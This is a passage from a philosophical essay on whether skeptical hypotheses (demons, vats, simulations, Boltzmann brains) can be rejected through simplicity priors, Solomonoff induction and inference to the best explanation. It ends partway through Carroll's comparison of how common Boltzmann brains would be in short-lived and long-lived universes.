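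Complex theories tend to outnumber simple ones because each thing added to a theory could be one way or another. Bradley's example is whether Newton's laws hold. If there is only one universe, there are two possibilities. If there is also a second universe in which someone simulates the first, Newton's laws may or may not hold there too, which makes four. We can also ask whether the deception is deliberate, and whether the apparent world consists of computer code or somebody's dream. Each question multiplies the versions of the skeptical hypothesis, and the more versions there are, the less probability each one gets.

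But dividing the skeptic's share of the probability among more hypotheses doesn't reduce the total. In the example with three simple theories and five complex ones, the complex theories still have a total probability of 1/2. This is a problem for any attempt to defeat skepticism by showing that the demon, the vat and the dream are each improbable, because a skeptic doesn't have to believe in a particular one. If there are a million skeptical hypotheses and each has a probability of one in two million, the probability that one of them is true is still 1/2.

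The same is true of lotteries, where each ticket will probably lose although one must win. In his paper on the vat, Huemer suggests that it seems wrong to conclude that a particular ticket will lose because we know that some ticket will win, and we have exactly the same grounds for expecting the winning ticket to lose. He says the vat is different because we do not know that one of the skeptical hypotheses is true. He is right, but if those hypotheses have a total probability of 1/2, someone who rejects each of them as improbable has an even chance of rejecting a true one.

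Bradley concludes that both arguments give the real-world hypothesis some support, but not much, and that skepticism remains "a serious alternative." The two arguments can be combined with each other and with any argument from evidence, so they may still be useful to someone who already has other reasons to reject skepticism.

### Simplicity without a bonus

Huemer prefers a different account of why simplicity matters. Suppose my lamp and my computer go off at the same moment. A power failure is a better explanation than a burned-out bulb and a computer crash, because a power failure would make them go off together, whereas two separate faults could have happened at any two times. Now suppose I left both on, went to Hawaii for six months, and came home to find them off. A power failure is still the simpler explanation, but two separate faults are now more probable. Half a year is plenty of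 time for both, while a power failure would have to be happening just as I got home. Huemer thinks it would be arbitrary to raise the probability of a power failure just because it is the simpler explanation.

In this example simplicity matters only through the likelihoods, which cannot help us choose between a real-world hypothesis and a demon hypothesis that make the evidence equally probable. Huemer adds that when we make theories specific enough to fit the data, the simpler theory's advantage shows up in its prior instead, much as the vat hypothesis's disadvantage did. For example, a straight line and a curve may both pass close to every point on a graph, but the curve needs three numbers to be right and the line only two.

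Shogenji tried to rule out skeptical hypotheses by penalizing their extra complexity, and Schupbach describes the difficulty Shogenji ran into. A slot machine shows green or blue each time someone presses a button, and in ten presses it has shown nine greens and one blue. The obvious model has a constant chance of green, estimated from the data as 0.9. A skeptic proposes that the chance is 0.9 for the first ten presses and zero after that. Shogenji rejects the skeptic's model because it has more adjustable numbers than it needs.

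Schupbach answers on the skeptic's behalf that the skeptical model need not have more adjustable numbers than the obvious one. The skeptic can fix the ten and the zero from the beginning and adjust only the chance before the change, which leaves one adjustable number. A Cartesian skeptic could do the same by specifying completely how the deception works. Shogenji bans models tailored to the data like this, but Schupbach objects that how someone came up with a model has no bearing on how good it is.

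Schupbach is right about that. But the skeptic's model, like Smithson's rival hypothesis, is one of very many, so it should have started with a tiny prior, no matter who thought of it or when. This argument applies to one specific skeptical hypothesis at a time, so it doesn't show that their combined prior is small.

### Shorter programs

Machine learning researchers state the problem more exactly. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) ask us to guess a rule that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a whole number in the same range. We have seen it turn 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11, and we must guess what it does to 0.

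Most people would guess that it leaves 0 alone. But 19¹⁶ different rules fit the three observations, which is about 288 quintillion, and exactly one in nineteen of them gives any particular answer for 0. One of the rules is:

x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

Here we take the remainder after dividing by 19. At 4, 8 and 11 one of the brackets is zero, so the rule leaves those numbers unchanged, but it turns 0 into 9. If all the rules were equally probable to begin with, we could learn nothing about the fourth result from the three observations. This is an example of a "No Free Lunch" theorem, which implies that a method of prediction can do better than chance on some rules only by doing worse than chance on others.

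The past success of simple rules is one more observation, so the same counting applies to it. If we treat every sequence of problems as equally probable, a long run of problems with simple answers does not make the next problem any more likely to have one.

Ebtekar and colleagues make the same point about evolution. They imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born to follow one of the possible rules, in a world where the correct answer is always the number itself. One number comes up each day, and only the creatures that answer correctly survive. After 4, 8 and 11 have come up, every survivor has got all three right. But if every rule was equally common at the start, only one survivor in nineteen will get a new number right on the fourth day, the same fraction as if they had all guessed. To learn anything, a creature, a machine or a person has to start with an *inductive bias*,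 a preference for some hypotheses over others that does not come from the data.

The paper applies this to Boltzmann brains, which form by a chance fluctuation of matter and have memories of a past they never had. Cosmologists worry about theories that predict a great many of them. Ebtekar and colleagues claim that, without an inductive bias, we would have to conclude that we are probably Boltzmann brains even if the universe contained none. As with the random pixels, if I thought every continuation of my experience equally probable, I would expect the order I remember to break down at once, as it would for a Boltzmann brain.

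Even if I knew the laws of physics, treating every state of the universe as equally probable would lead me to expect "heat death," the state of maximum disorder, in which nothing useful can happen. I would then have a Boltzmann brain's expectations, though I wouldn't necessarily believe that I am one. This is still a good reason to think that assigning equal probabilities gives disastrous results whatever cosmologists discover.

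In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed the bias that Ebtekar and colleagues recommend. He treated each hypothesis as a computer program that prints the data, including data nobody has seen yet. Each additional bit (a 0 or a 1) in the program halves its prior, so a hypothesis that takes ten more bits to write is about a thousand times less probable. The program "leave the number alone" is very short, so it has a much higher prior than the rule with the three brackets.

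In *A Lower Bound on the Probability of Skeptical Scenarios*, Gabriel Wu applies a similar prior to Beatriz, an invented goddess who created everything we observe and has three eyes, slimy green skin, 17 horns and an 18-digit favorite number. A program for her universe has to produce everything in ours and also describe Beatriz, and each arbitrary detail makes the program longer.

There is a limit to how improbable such a story can become. A program could compute the history of the ordinary universe, find the person who is thinking of the story, and read it from their brain instead of spelling out the details. Wu estimates that specifying the second when they think of it would take 60 bits, picking out the sun from all the stars 80, and picking out one human being 35. He rounds the total up to 200. On his version of the prior, any scenario that anyone can think of is then at least 2⁻⁴⁰⁰ times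 as probable as the ordinary view, or roughly one in 10¹²⁰. Wu agrees that this is far too small to worry about.

### Short in which language?

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Schwarz points out that in a suitably designed language, any theory can be a single letter. The letter D, for example, could stand for the whole demon hypothesis. Ebtekar and colleagues go further and note that *any* prior can be presented as a preference for short descriptions in some language.

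Defenders of Solomonoff usually reply that the choice of language makes only a limited difference. A program written in one general-purpose language will run in another if we add an interpreter, whose length doesn't depend on the program's. This extra length matters less as data accumulate, which is reassuring in science. But data can't offset it when the hypothesis is data-independent. If the demon takes 50 bits more than the real world in one language and 50 bits fewer in another, the odds in the two languages differ by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, however much data we collect.

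Schwarz concludes that there must be a privileged language in which to measure simplicity. He admits he does not know how to define it, though he is tempted by the idea that its basic words would name the most natural properties. He adds that everyone faces this problem, not just Solomonoff. For example, philosophers invented the word "grue" for things that are green if we observe them before a certain date and blue otherwise. All the green emeralds seen before that date are also grue, so only an objective difference between the two words can explain why we should expect later emeralds to be green rather than blue.

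Ebtekar and colleagues treat simplicity as relative rather than absolute, measuring how long a program has to be for someone who already has certain information and tools. For example, the short instruction "Text of Hamlet" works only if you have a copy of the play. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that another method of prediction can do substantially better than theirs only if it already contains information we lack about the data, and no small program can create that information from nothing.

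This is an excellent reason to *predict* with such a prior, at least for someone with unlimited computing power (no real computer could fully carry out Solomonoff's method). It is a much weaker reason to reject the demon. A demon who gives me exactly the experiences of a real life will never make my predictions fail, so I would predict just as well if I believed in him. The skeptic would also ask where I got the information I use to measure simplicity, since the demon could have supplied it.

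### Starting with trust

In his post about computer simulations, Schwarz says that skeptical hypotheses deserve negligible priors, even before we have found the right measure of simplicity. One of his examples is a world that is just like ours until today and turns into plum jam tomorrow. However we count them, at least as many worlds break their past patterns as keep to them. We don't take the plum jam hypothesis seriously, so we must think that each world of that kind is much less probable than a world that keeps to its past patterns.

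Schwarz treats deception in the same way. All his evidence is compatible with his being Napoleon, leading his troops across a battlefield while it seems to him that he is typing in a café, but he gives this practically no credence. Even if Chalmers is right that people in a simulation have mostly true beliefs about tables and trees, Schwarz objects to the additional layer of reality outside the simulation. He compares it to angels made of ectoplasm who fill the café without interacting with ordinary matter.

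The angels are a better comparison for the demon than the jam is, because we will know about the jam by tomorrow night, but no observation will ever count for or against the angels. Most people would still say that the angels are very improbable, not merely that we can't tell. Someone who agrees already assigns a low prior to one hypothesis that no observation can test, and needs a reason to treat the demon differently.

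Schwarz asks whether this is question-begging against someone who believes we are in a simulation. "Of course it is," he answers, adding that we should not try to argue with skeptics on their own ground. Any argument for a low prior rests on some assumption that a skeptic can reject. But if begging the question is acceptable here, it would be good to know why the skeptic can't do it too.

Vogel (1993), in *Dismissing Skeptical Possibilities*, examines the idea that we may reject skeptical hypotheses simply because they are skeptical. One of his objections is that this idea doesn't explain why such hypotheses bother anybody. We reject a contradiction as soon as we recognize it. If skeptical hypotheses were just as plainly defective, it would be hard to see how they could ever seem like a threat.

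Vogel also objects that a special rule against skepticism explains nothing. If I ask why I may reject skeptical hypotheses, the only answer is that I may. He accepts that some facts about what we should believe may have no explanation, but he thinks we should assume as few of them as possible. Scientists already rely on simplicity, even if nobody can explain why simpler theories are better, so using it against the skeptic adds no new unexplained fact, whereas a special rule does.

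Vogel's other objections involve particular cases. In one, Duke remembers taking a pill from one of two bottles, one containing aspirin and the other LSD, but he can't remember which. He then seems to see a rabbit. If he could always dismiss the possibility that his senses are deceiving him, he could conclude that there is a rabbit, that he is not hallucinating, and therefore that he took the aspirin, even though he has no evidence about which bottle he chose.

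We could limit the rule to hypotheses on which *all* of a person's experience is deceptive. Vogel then describes Frank, who leads an ordinary life until he seems to wake up as a strange creature in a laboratory. Once he is used to this, he seems to wake up again somewhere else, and this keeps happening. The limited rule tells Frank to reject the hypothesis that everything he has ever experienced was an illusion, but Vogel thinks Frank should perhaps suspend judgment.

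In one of Vogel's examples, an art historian named Sam is looking at the Ghent Altarpiece. An inscription credits both Jan van Eyck and his brother Hubert, but Vogel supposes that the evidence slightly favors Jan alone. Sam considers three hypotheses: that Jan painted it alone, that both brothers painted it, and that Sam is a brain in a vat who only seems to see a painting. If Sam needs a special rule to prefer the Jan hypothesis to the vat hypothesis, the two must be equally good by ordinary standards. But the Jan hypothesis is better by those standards than the two-brothers hypothesis, so the vat hypothesis must be better than it too. That is absurd, and Vogel calls the rule "too blunt an instrument."

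These cases are convincing objections to a rule that we use only to break ties, or to one that allows no exceptions, but they are much weaker objections to a low prior. Sam could give the vat a probability of one in a billion and divide nearly all the rest between Jan alone and the two brothers, at 60% and 40%. He would then rank all three hypotheses without contradiction. A hypothesis that starts with a low prior can also become more probable with evidence, so Duke can take his memory of the bottles into account, and Frank can grow more suspicious each time he wakes up.

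Vogel's complaint about unexplained facts is harder for Schwarz to answer. His best reply is that giving the vat hypothesis a low prior requires no special rule. Anyone who expects the world not to turn into jam, and who assumes there are no unseen angels in an apparently half-empty café, already has very unequal priors about things they have not observed. We would like an explanation of why those priors are correct, but we would need one even if nobody had thought of a brain in a vat.

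### If priors are only personal

Philosophers who treat priors as personal confidence can stop looking for an explanation and require only that priors obey the rules of probability. This would change very little in practice, because most people think the real world is far more probable than a demon.

But the view that there are no standards for priors protects some very strange people. *Skepticism and Wacky Priors* describes a "counter-inductivist," who takes the long history of sunrises as strong evidence that the sun will not rise tomorrow. The counter-inductivist can update correctly on all the evidence and never contradict themselves. Bradley quotes Bertrand Russell on a lunatic who believes he is a poached egg. If there are no standards for priors, the lunatic can be "condemned solely on the ground that he is in a minority." Bradley adds that anyone who accepts this has bigger problems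 than whether there is an external world.

*Skepticism and Wacky Priors* ends with the hope that general principles such as coherence, unity and simplicity will favor some priors over others. Without them, it may just be an inexplicable fact that one prior is correct, and we would be remarkably lucky if it were ours. The post suggests that even this dogmatic position might be better than the alternative.

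If any coherent prior is acceptable, a skeptic can give the demon a probability of 99%, and someone else can give it a probability of one in a billion. On this view, the skeptic can't show that nobody is justified in believing in the real world, because that would require a standard that the low prior fails to meet, and coherence is the only standard.

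## Whether the real world is the better explanation

Another way to defend the real world starts from how we choose between explanations. Suppose you come home to a wet kitchen floor, a damp patch on the ceiling above it and an apologetic note from the neighbor upstairs. You conclude that the neighbor's bath overflowed, although you didn't see it happen. A spilled glass, an old stain and a note about last week's noise would also account for everything you found, but you would hardly consider that. You have made an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence better than its rivals would. Philosophers also call this abduction. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) notes that the word first referred to the use of explanatory reasoning in thinking up hypotheses, not in justifying them.)

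*Skepticism and Spatial Objects* (Hasan, 2018) lists some virtues that make one explanation better than another. Other things being equal, a better explanation accounts for more of the evidence, leaves less of what it assumes unexplained, and assumes fewer things and fewer kinds of thing. Anyone can explain more by assuming more, or simplify by explaining less, so a good explanation has to account for a lot of evidence with few assumptions. The overflowing bath accounts for the floor, the ceiling and the note together, whereas without it, finding all three on the same evening would be a coincidence.

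Bertrand Russell applied this reasoning to the external world in 1912. In *Abduction, Skepticism, and Indirect Realism*, Carter quotes his example of a cat that appears first in one part of a room and then in another. A real cat would have walked across while Russell wasn't looking. If the cat is only a series of his experiences, it stopped existing and then came into existence somewhere else. A real cat also gets hungry between meals, but a patch of color can't be hungry, so the cat's behavior at dinnertime would make no sense.

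This argument works well against a skeptic who says only that something other than physical objects causes my experience, because the claim doesn't explain why my experience is orderly. It doesn't work against the hypothesis that my experience comes from a computer that keeps a record of the cat, moves it across the room while I'm away and makes it hungrier by the hour.

### Two things in one place

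Jonathan Vogel tried to answer the more detailed hypothesis in *Cartesian Skepticism and Inference to the Best Explanation* (1990). He imagines a computer with a file for every object I believe in, where the files affect one another just as the objects would. When a real wind would blow a paper off my desk, the wind file activates the paper file, and I have the same sensations. If the merits of an explanation lie in its structure, a skeptical hypothesis with the same structure should be just as good an explanation. As Carter reports, Vogel concedes that most appeals to simplicity and explanatory power fail for this reason.

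But Vogel thinks the copy cannot be perfect, which makes the computer the worse explanation. Suppose there is a hyacinth beside my door. The computer's file for the hyacinth isn't beside a door, so it must represent that location some other way, such as with the coordinates (3, 1, 0). In the real world, an umbrella stand can't be where the hyacinth already is. Vogel regards this as a necessary truth about physical objects, so we need no law of nature to explain it. But a second file could contain the same coordinates. If the computer has no rule against this, the skeptic hasn't explained why I never see two solid things in the same place. If it does have a rule, the skeptic has added a regularity that the real-world hypothesis doesn't need.

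The philosopher Bas van Fraassen has objected that our best explanation may only be the best of a bad lot, so beating a rival does not make it worth believing. Carter replies that the computer hypothesis is not a bad explanation, since it was designed to be almost as good an explanation as the real world. That helps against van Fraassen's objection, but it doesn't show how much the computer hypothesis's one extra rule matters. Solomonoff's prior halves for every additional bit, so a 3-bit rule makes the hypothesis 8 times less probable, and a 20-bit rule makes it about a million times less probable.

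Carter objects that physics keeps objects apart. The Pauli exclusion principle, which physicists established by experiment, keeps electrons from crowding together, but it doesn't apply to particles of light. If physics is why the umbrella stand can't go where the hyacinth is, the real world needs a rule too, and neither hypothesis has the advantage.

Vogel's second example doesn't depend on what matter is made of. In any triangle, each side is shorter than the other two put together. If the hyacinth is one meter from the door and four meters from the gate, the door and the gate can't be more than five meters apart. A computer, though, could record the distances as one, four and nine meters. It would avoid such mistakes if it calculated every distance from coordinates, but it might not have worked that way, so the skeptic has to assume that it does.

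Hasan argues that this doesn't help against an infallible demon. Suppose the demon deceives me by imagining a complete three-dimensional world and giving me the experiences I would have in it. The demon can't imagine a triangle with sides of one, four and nine meters, because such a triangle is impossible, so the truths of geometry hold in the demon's imagination too. Kevin McCain, who defends Vogel, replies that the demon still has to choose this plan and stick to it. Hasan answers that the real world also happens to have one arrangement rather than another and to be stable, so both sides seem to make the same assumptions.

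### What changes when I move

Laurence BonJour approached the demon hypothesis by distinguishing two kinds of explanation. An explanation is "analog" if the features of things explain the features of experience more or less directly. It is "digital" if someone or something represents a world and then produces the experiences that world would have caused, as the demon does. A digital explanation succeeds only if the represented world really would have caused those experiences and the deceiver can imitate its effects. The corresponding analog explanation requires only the first condition, so BonJour suggested that less could go wrong with it. He was tentative because the imitation can't fail if the deceiver is God.

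BonJour's evidence for a real world was the way things look as we move around them. As I turn a matchbox in my hand, I see four-sided shapes that change gradually, sometimes one at a time and sometimes two or three joined together. Hasan explains these shapes as perspectival projections of one box. If you held a pane of glass between your eye and the box and traced the box's outline on it, as the artist Leon Battista Alberti described in 1436, the tracing would be such a projection. It is the pattern that straight lines from the box to your eye make where they cross the glass.

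A single projection can mislead. Three lines that meet in a Y might be the corner of a box or three separate sticks whose ends happen to line up from where I am. I can find out by stepping to one side. The lines of a corner will still meet, though at slightly different angles, while gaps will appear between the sticks.

The geometry is simple. If the glass is at distance f from my eye, and an object of height h is at distance d, the height of its projection is:

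f × h / d

When the glass is half a meter away, a two-meter door's projection on it is 25 centimeters high from four meters away and 12.5 centimeters high from eight. When I look straight out of the side of a train, the same formula, with the train's speed in place of the door's height, gives the speed at which things cross the glass. At 20 meters per second, a fence post 5 meters away crosses at 2 meters per second, and a barn 500 meters away crosses at 2 centimeters per second. So one relation explains both why doors look smaller as I back away and why fence posts go by so much faster than barns.

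Hasan compares this with a computer that has a separate link from each of my possible positions to the picture I should see there. The computer could produce the same pictures, but each would need its own explanation. One response is that the computer could also use the formula, as video games do. It would then represent a three-dimensional world and calculate how that world looks from a given point, so the explanation would be digital.

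Hasan thinks digital explanations, such as the demon hypothesis, have to include something extra. The demon needs an idea of every object in the real world and every part of each object, so the hypothesis is no simpler for having only two minds in it. The demon also needs a lasting intention to deceive me. Without one, it is hard to explain why I see only what would reach my eyes from where I am standing, when the demon is also imagining the molecules in the wall and places far out of sight. In the real world, I don't see them because they don't affect my eyes.

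A skeptic could replace the intention with a program that always shows me the view from one pair of imaginary eyes. The program adds little, but the computer and whatever built it would still be additions to the world it simulates. Hasan's argument therefore seems to give the real world some advantage over each of the traditional skeptical hypotheses. He doesn't claim in this paper to have shown that the real world is more probable than all of them combined.

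### Being round and looking round

Gifford (2013), in *Skepticism and elegance*, objects that Vogel ignores the difference between an object's having certain properties and its appearing to have them. In a shop window, for example, the reflection of a streetlamp can seem to stand inside a mannequin, although the two are in different places. So even if two things can never be in the same place, they could still look as if they are. The real-world hypothesis needs further assumptions about light, eyes and brains to explain why solid things usually look separate. A computer could leave its files unchanged and follow a rule about what it shows me, so both hypotheses would need extra assumptions.

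McCain disagrees with Gifford. One reply on Vogel's behalf is that the computer hypothesis must also connect the computer's files with my experience, since a file about a hyacinth looks nothing like a hyacinth. If both hypotheses need such a connection, it favors neither, and the computer hypothesis still needs the extra rule about coordinates. But this assumes that the two connections are equally complicated, which a skeptic can dispute.

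Hasan's geometry narrows the gap by explaining why a round coin usually looks elliptical, but it can't explain why activity in my brain should feel like anything. That is equally mysterious if my brain is in a vat, so the mystery doesn't favor the vat hypothesis. The comparison with a demon is less clear, because the demon's victim might have no brain.

Gifford also objects that Vogel's strategy, if it worked, would remove skeptical doubts even when we should have them. Suppose trustworthy friends warn me that they will put a virtual-reality headset on me while I sleep, and that it is so good I won't notice it. The next morning I seem to see a table. If a real table is always the simplest explanation of seeming to see one, I could apparently ignore the warning.

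McCain rejects this objection too, and it has a good answer. I have to explain all my evidence, which includes the warning. A headset would explain both the warning and why I seem to see a table, whereas if the table is real, my friends were joking or something went wrong with their plan. So the best explanation of what I see may no longer be the best once I include the warning.

### Why a better explanation should be more likely to be true

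Even if the real world is the best explanation of my experience, I might still ask why that is a reason to believe in it. *Does Skepticism Presuppose Explanationism?* (Beebe, 2017) quotes van Fraassen's view that we value simple and powerful theories because of our own interests and pleasures. If so, a theory's simplicity and power are not evidence that it is true.

Beebe replies that skeptics rely on explanation themselves. The possibility that the animal in the zoo pen is a lion doesn't bother anyone who can see stripes, even though a lion is not a zebra. The possibility that it is a disguised mule is more troubling because it would explain the stripes. A skeptical hypothesis also doesn't have to contradict the belief it threatens. G. E. Moore told a story about a Duke of Devonshire who dreamed that he was speaking in the House of Lords, then woke up and found that he was. The duke believed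 something true while dreaming, but the dream explains how he could believe it without knowing it. Beebe concludes that anyone who feels the force of skepticism already accepts that explanations affect what we should believe.

Someone who reasons with probabilities can account for the zebra case without mentioning explanation, because a well-disguised mule would look striped and a lion almost never would. Stewart Cohen, whom Beebe quotes in a note, raises a harder case. The hypothesis that the animal is not a zebra but looks just like one makes the stripes certain, yet it doesn't seem to raise any doubt until we hear how it could be true. But this bare hypothesis can't be less probable than the disguised mule, because a disguised mule is one way for it to be true. Describing the disguise makes the possibility more vivid without making it more probable. So Beebe may be right about why we find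 skeptical hypotheses compelling, but this doesn't show that better explanations are more likely to be true.

We could try to learn from experience that good explanations are usually true, as when we suppose that a neighbor's bath has overflowed and then find that it has. But this record is made up of beliefs about things like baths and neighbors, which the skeptic questions. In *The abductivist reply to skepticism* (2009), Beebe argued that most versions of the explanatory reply to skepticism have fatal problems, and that only rationalist versions, which hold that we can know a priori that a good explanation is probable, can avoid them. McCain thinks Beebe didn't adequately support the claim that the reply must be rationalist.

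Any attempt to justify inference to the best explanation may have to rely on that same method. Carter points out that this is true of every basic way of reasoning, and he doesn't think it defeats the explanatory reply. He also quotes David Enoch and Joshua Schechter, who observe that there must be some principled reason why we may use this method and not "Inference to the Third Worst Explanation."

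### Probabilities we could know without looking

If we know a priori that the real world is probable, we need to say what "probable" means. It can't mean that beliefs like ours are usually true in the actual world, because we couldn't know that a priori. Hasan's *In Defense of Rationalism about Abductive Inference* also points out that a demon's victim has almost no true beliefs about the external world, so on this definition the victim's experience wouldn't make the real world probable.

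BonJour suggested looking at all possible worlds instead. He thought worlds in which this kind of reasoning regularly fails are rare. But there may be infinitely many worlds of both kinds, and then their proportions depend on the order in which we count them. If we list the positive whole numbers in the usual order, the proportion of even numbers approaches one half. If we put four odd numbers before each even one, as in 1, 3, 5, 7, 2, 9, 11, 13, 15, 4 and so on, the proportion approaches one fifth, although the list still includes every number exactly once. Beebe objects that possible worlds have no natural order, so it isn't clear what "rare" means.

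Hasan prefers John Maynard Keynes's view that probability is a relation between propositions. On this view, one proposition can support another to a lesser degree than "this figure is a triangle" supports "this figure has three sides," which it guarantees, and we can sometimes grasp this support by thinking about the propositions. The philosopher Frank Ramsey objected that he did not perceive any such relations. He suspected that nobody else did either, because people agreed so little about what the relations were. Richard Fumerton thinks Keynes's view would let us avoid skepticism, but he can't quite believe that he is aware of such relations.

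Hasan says that people do agree about simple cases, and he supports this with the geometry of projection. A coin is more likely to look elliptical than circular, because there are many more places from which it looks elliptical. Most people would accept this without doing an experiment. But this reasoning treats viewpoints in equal volumes of space as equally probable, so it relies on the principle of indifference. It also covers only how a coin would probably look *if there is one*, while the skeptic wants to know how probable it was that there were any coins.

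### Whether we infer the world at all

Most people look and see a table, without ever inferring that it is there from the way their sensations are arranged. Defenders of the explanatory reply can say that we infer it unconsciously, or that we could produce the argument if we had to. Ernest Sosa, whom Carter quotes, objects to the second claim. If I have only guessed that a theorem is true, being able to prove it doesn't make my guess knowledge.

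Sosa also doubts that experience gives us enough evidence. We must describe our evidence without assuming anything about the external world, or we assume what we set out to prove. But if we describe only how things seem, we may not have enough reliable patterns to support a theory of the whole world. Carter thinks this dilemma defeats the explanatory reply. It does create a problem for Hasan's test with the three lines. I can describe a Y-shaped pattern without assuming that there is a box. But to compare the pattern before and after I step aside, I have to trust my memory, and I seem to assume that I have a body that can move.

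In *Effective Sceptical Hypotheses*, Reynolds argues that skeptics mislead us into treating our perceptual beliefs as inferences to the best explanation. He thinks perception justifies them in a different way, one that skeptical hypotheses should not put in doubt. Carter also thinks we know about tables without inferring that they exist, but he still gives explanation a limited role. He thinks that once perception has taught us enough, the reliability of our senses best explains how we learned it, and that understanding this improves the knowledge we already had.

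The skeptic still has an argument if we give up the inference. Vogel (2019), in *Is Cartesian Skepticism Too Cartesian?*, imagines twins, Homer and Rex, who are identical down to the last molecule. If I see Homer, I can't know by perception alone that he is not Rex, because either twin would have the same effect on my eyes. This is true whether or not I infer anything from my sensations. A skeptic can then say that a table and a suitable computer would also have the same effect on me, so I can't know by perception that I am seeing a table.

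We need to say how the table differs from Homer. One difference is that, with no other information, Homer and Rex were equally likely to be there. If a table was a billion times as likely as the computer, the cases differ, but saying so means comparing priors again.

### What explanation adds to probability

Vogel's argument about the hyacinth can also be put in terms of priors and likelihoods. Suppose that one in a hundred of the computers that could be producing my experience has a rule against putting two objects in the same place, and that the others would certainly have shown me solid things overlapping by now. As in Huemer's argument about the vat, the skeptical hypothesis loses a factor of 100 either way, in its prior if it includes the rule and in its likelihood if it doesn't.

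We don't need a separate standard for explanations here, because an unexplained coincidence already lowers a hypothesis's likelihood and an extra assumption already lowers its prior. Giving the real world a bonus for being the better explanation would count the same advantage twice.

In 2013 William Roche and Elliott Sober argued that explanatoriness is never evidence in its own right. Suppose I know from a survey that 80% of people with lung cancer were smokers (the figure is invented). If all I know about Sam is that he has lung cancer, the probability that he smoked is 80%. At first I think that a gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer, but then I learn that smoking causes lung cancer, so Sam's smoking would explain his illness. The probability that he smoked is still 80%, so once I know about the cancer, the fact that smoking would explain it makes no difference.

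Marc Lange replied in 2017 that explanatoriness can be evidentially relevant. One way to resist the argument starts with the survey, which already shows how often smoking and cancer occur together. Suppose instead that a factory worker has a rash and nobody has surveyed the effects of a new chemical at the factory. Before considering the rash, I put the chance that he handled the chemical at 10%. I also think there is an even chance that the chemical causes rashes. If it does, half the people who handle it get one; otherwise their rate is 5%, the same as everyone else's. Given the rash, the probability that he handled the chemical is about 38%. If I then learn that the chemical does cause rashes, so that handling it would explain his, the probability rises to about 53%.

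Roche and Sober can answer that once I know the new likelihood is 50%, it makes no further difference whether the chemical *explains* the rash. That seems right. But I got the figure by learning about causes, not by counting cases, so explanatory information can tell us what the probabilities should be when we have no frequency data.

In reply to Roche and Sober, McCain and Ted Poston suggested another role for explanation. Two people may give a hypothesis the same probability, but the one who understands why it would be true may have less reason to change their mind when new evidence arrives. This could matter a great deal in science, but it can't help with a data-independent skeptical hypothesis.

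If the demon hypothesis predicts exactly the experiences of a real life, the real world's advantage as an explanation can matter only as a reason to give it a higher prior. Suppose we can see a priori that a world of lasting objects is more probable than a demon who imagines those same objects and also wants to deceive me. Then comparing the explanations gives us a reason for our priors that we could not get by counting cases. Someone who shares Ramsey's doubts will deny that we can see this a priori.

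## Boltzmann brains, a skeptical hypothesis drawn from physics

Skeptics rarely claim to have evidence for the vat or the demon. They point out that nobody can rule it out, and the dispute is then about priors. Boltzmann brains, which form by chance and have false memories, are different because there is an argument from well-tested physics that I am probably one. If the argument works, a low prior may not be enough to reject the hypothesis, since strong evidence can overcome a low prior, as Susan's three positive tests did.

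Hardly anyone who presents the argument believes its conclusion. Cosmologists mostly use the argument against theories of the universe that seem to lead to that conclusion, while philosophers mostly want to know where the argument goes wrong.

### Entropy and chance

The entropy of a thing depends on how many ways its microscopic parts could be arranged without making a visible difference. Suppose a box contains ten gas molecules, each as likely to be in the left half as in the right. There are 1,024 ways to distribute them. In 252 of these, five molecules are on each side, but only one puts all ten on the left. An even spread therefore has higher entropy. (Entropy is the logarithm of the number of arrangements, multiplied by a constant. The formula is on the tombstone of the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann.)

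According to the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of a closed system stays the same or rises. In the late nineteenth century, Boltzmann and others explained this as a matter of probability. Gas released into a box spreads out because nearly all its possible arrangements are spread out. By the same reasoning, a spread-out gas could gather by chance in one half of the box. Ten molecules will all be in the left half about one time in a thousand. Norton (2022), in *You are not a Boltzmann Brain*, puts the number of molecules in an ordinary volume of gas at about 10²⁴. The probability that they are all in the left half is a decimal with about 300 billion trillion zeros before the first nonzero digit.

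The laws governing molecules work equally well forward and backward in time. Suppose I find all ten molecules in the left half of the box and know nothing else about it. It is much more likely that they were spread out a moment ago and happened to drift left than that they were packed into the leftmost quarter and are now spreading out, because the probability of finding all ten in that quarter is only about one in a million. So if all I know is that entropy is low now, I should expect it to have been higher before and to be higher later.

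We believe that entropy was lower in the past, as it was before milk was mixed into a cup of coffee. Physicists account for this with the past hypothesis, which holds that the universe began in a state of very low entropy. Boltzmann suggested something similar in 1896 and admitted that he could not prove it. According to *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (Carroll, 2017), he also offered another explanation, which he credited to his assistant. The universe might be infinitely old and almost entirely in equilibrium, the state of maximum entropy, and our part of it might be a huge chance fluctuation.

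In 1931 Arthur Eddington objected that small fluctuations are enormously more common than large ones, so a fluctuation containing some physicists should have no more order in it than physicists need. Richard Feynman added that if the order we see were a fluctuation, we should expect to find disorder whenever we looked somewhere new. In 2004 Andreas Albrecht and Lorenzo Sorbo extended this reasoning to the smallest fluctuation that contains an observer, which would be little more than a brain.

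On a planet warmed by a star, evolution is more likely than chance to produce brains. But Carroll argues that a universe in equilibrium has no stars or planets, and that a fluctuation large enough to produce them would be much rarer than one that produced a brain directly.

### How many there could be

For most of the twentieth century, cosmologists expected the universe either to collapse or to expand until almost nothing was left in it, so they had no reason to worry about brains forming by chance. In 1998, astronomers found that the expansion is speeding up. The simplest explanation is that empty space has a small, constant energy. If so, the universe could last forever, and quantum theory implies that it would never cool to absolute zero. The remaining warmth might produce fluctuations. *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse* (2026) describes a brain that appears out of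 empty space, convinced that it has just eaten a sandwich and lives in a world full of people.

Carroll estimates how rare such brains would be. The probability of a fluctuation that lowers entropy by ΔS is roughly e^(−ΔS), where e is about 2.718. For a brain, ΔS is the energy of its matter divided by the temperature of empty space. Carroll assumes that a brain needs at least 6 × 10²³ protons and neutrons, which is about a gram. Each has an energy of about 10⁹ electron volts, and the temperature, in the same units, is about 10⁻³³:

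ΔS ≈ (6 × 10²³ × 10⁹) / 10⁻³³ ≈ 10⁶⁶

He then compares two imaginary universes, both about as large as the observable part of ours. One lasts about as long as ours has so far. The other lasts long enough to return by chance to an earlier state.

| | Short-lived universe | Long-lived universe |
|---|---|---|
| Duration in seconds | 10¹⁸ | e^(10¹²²) |
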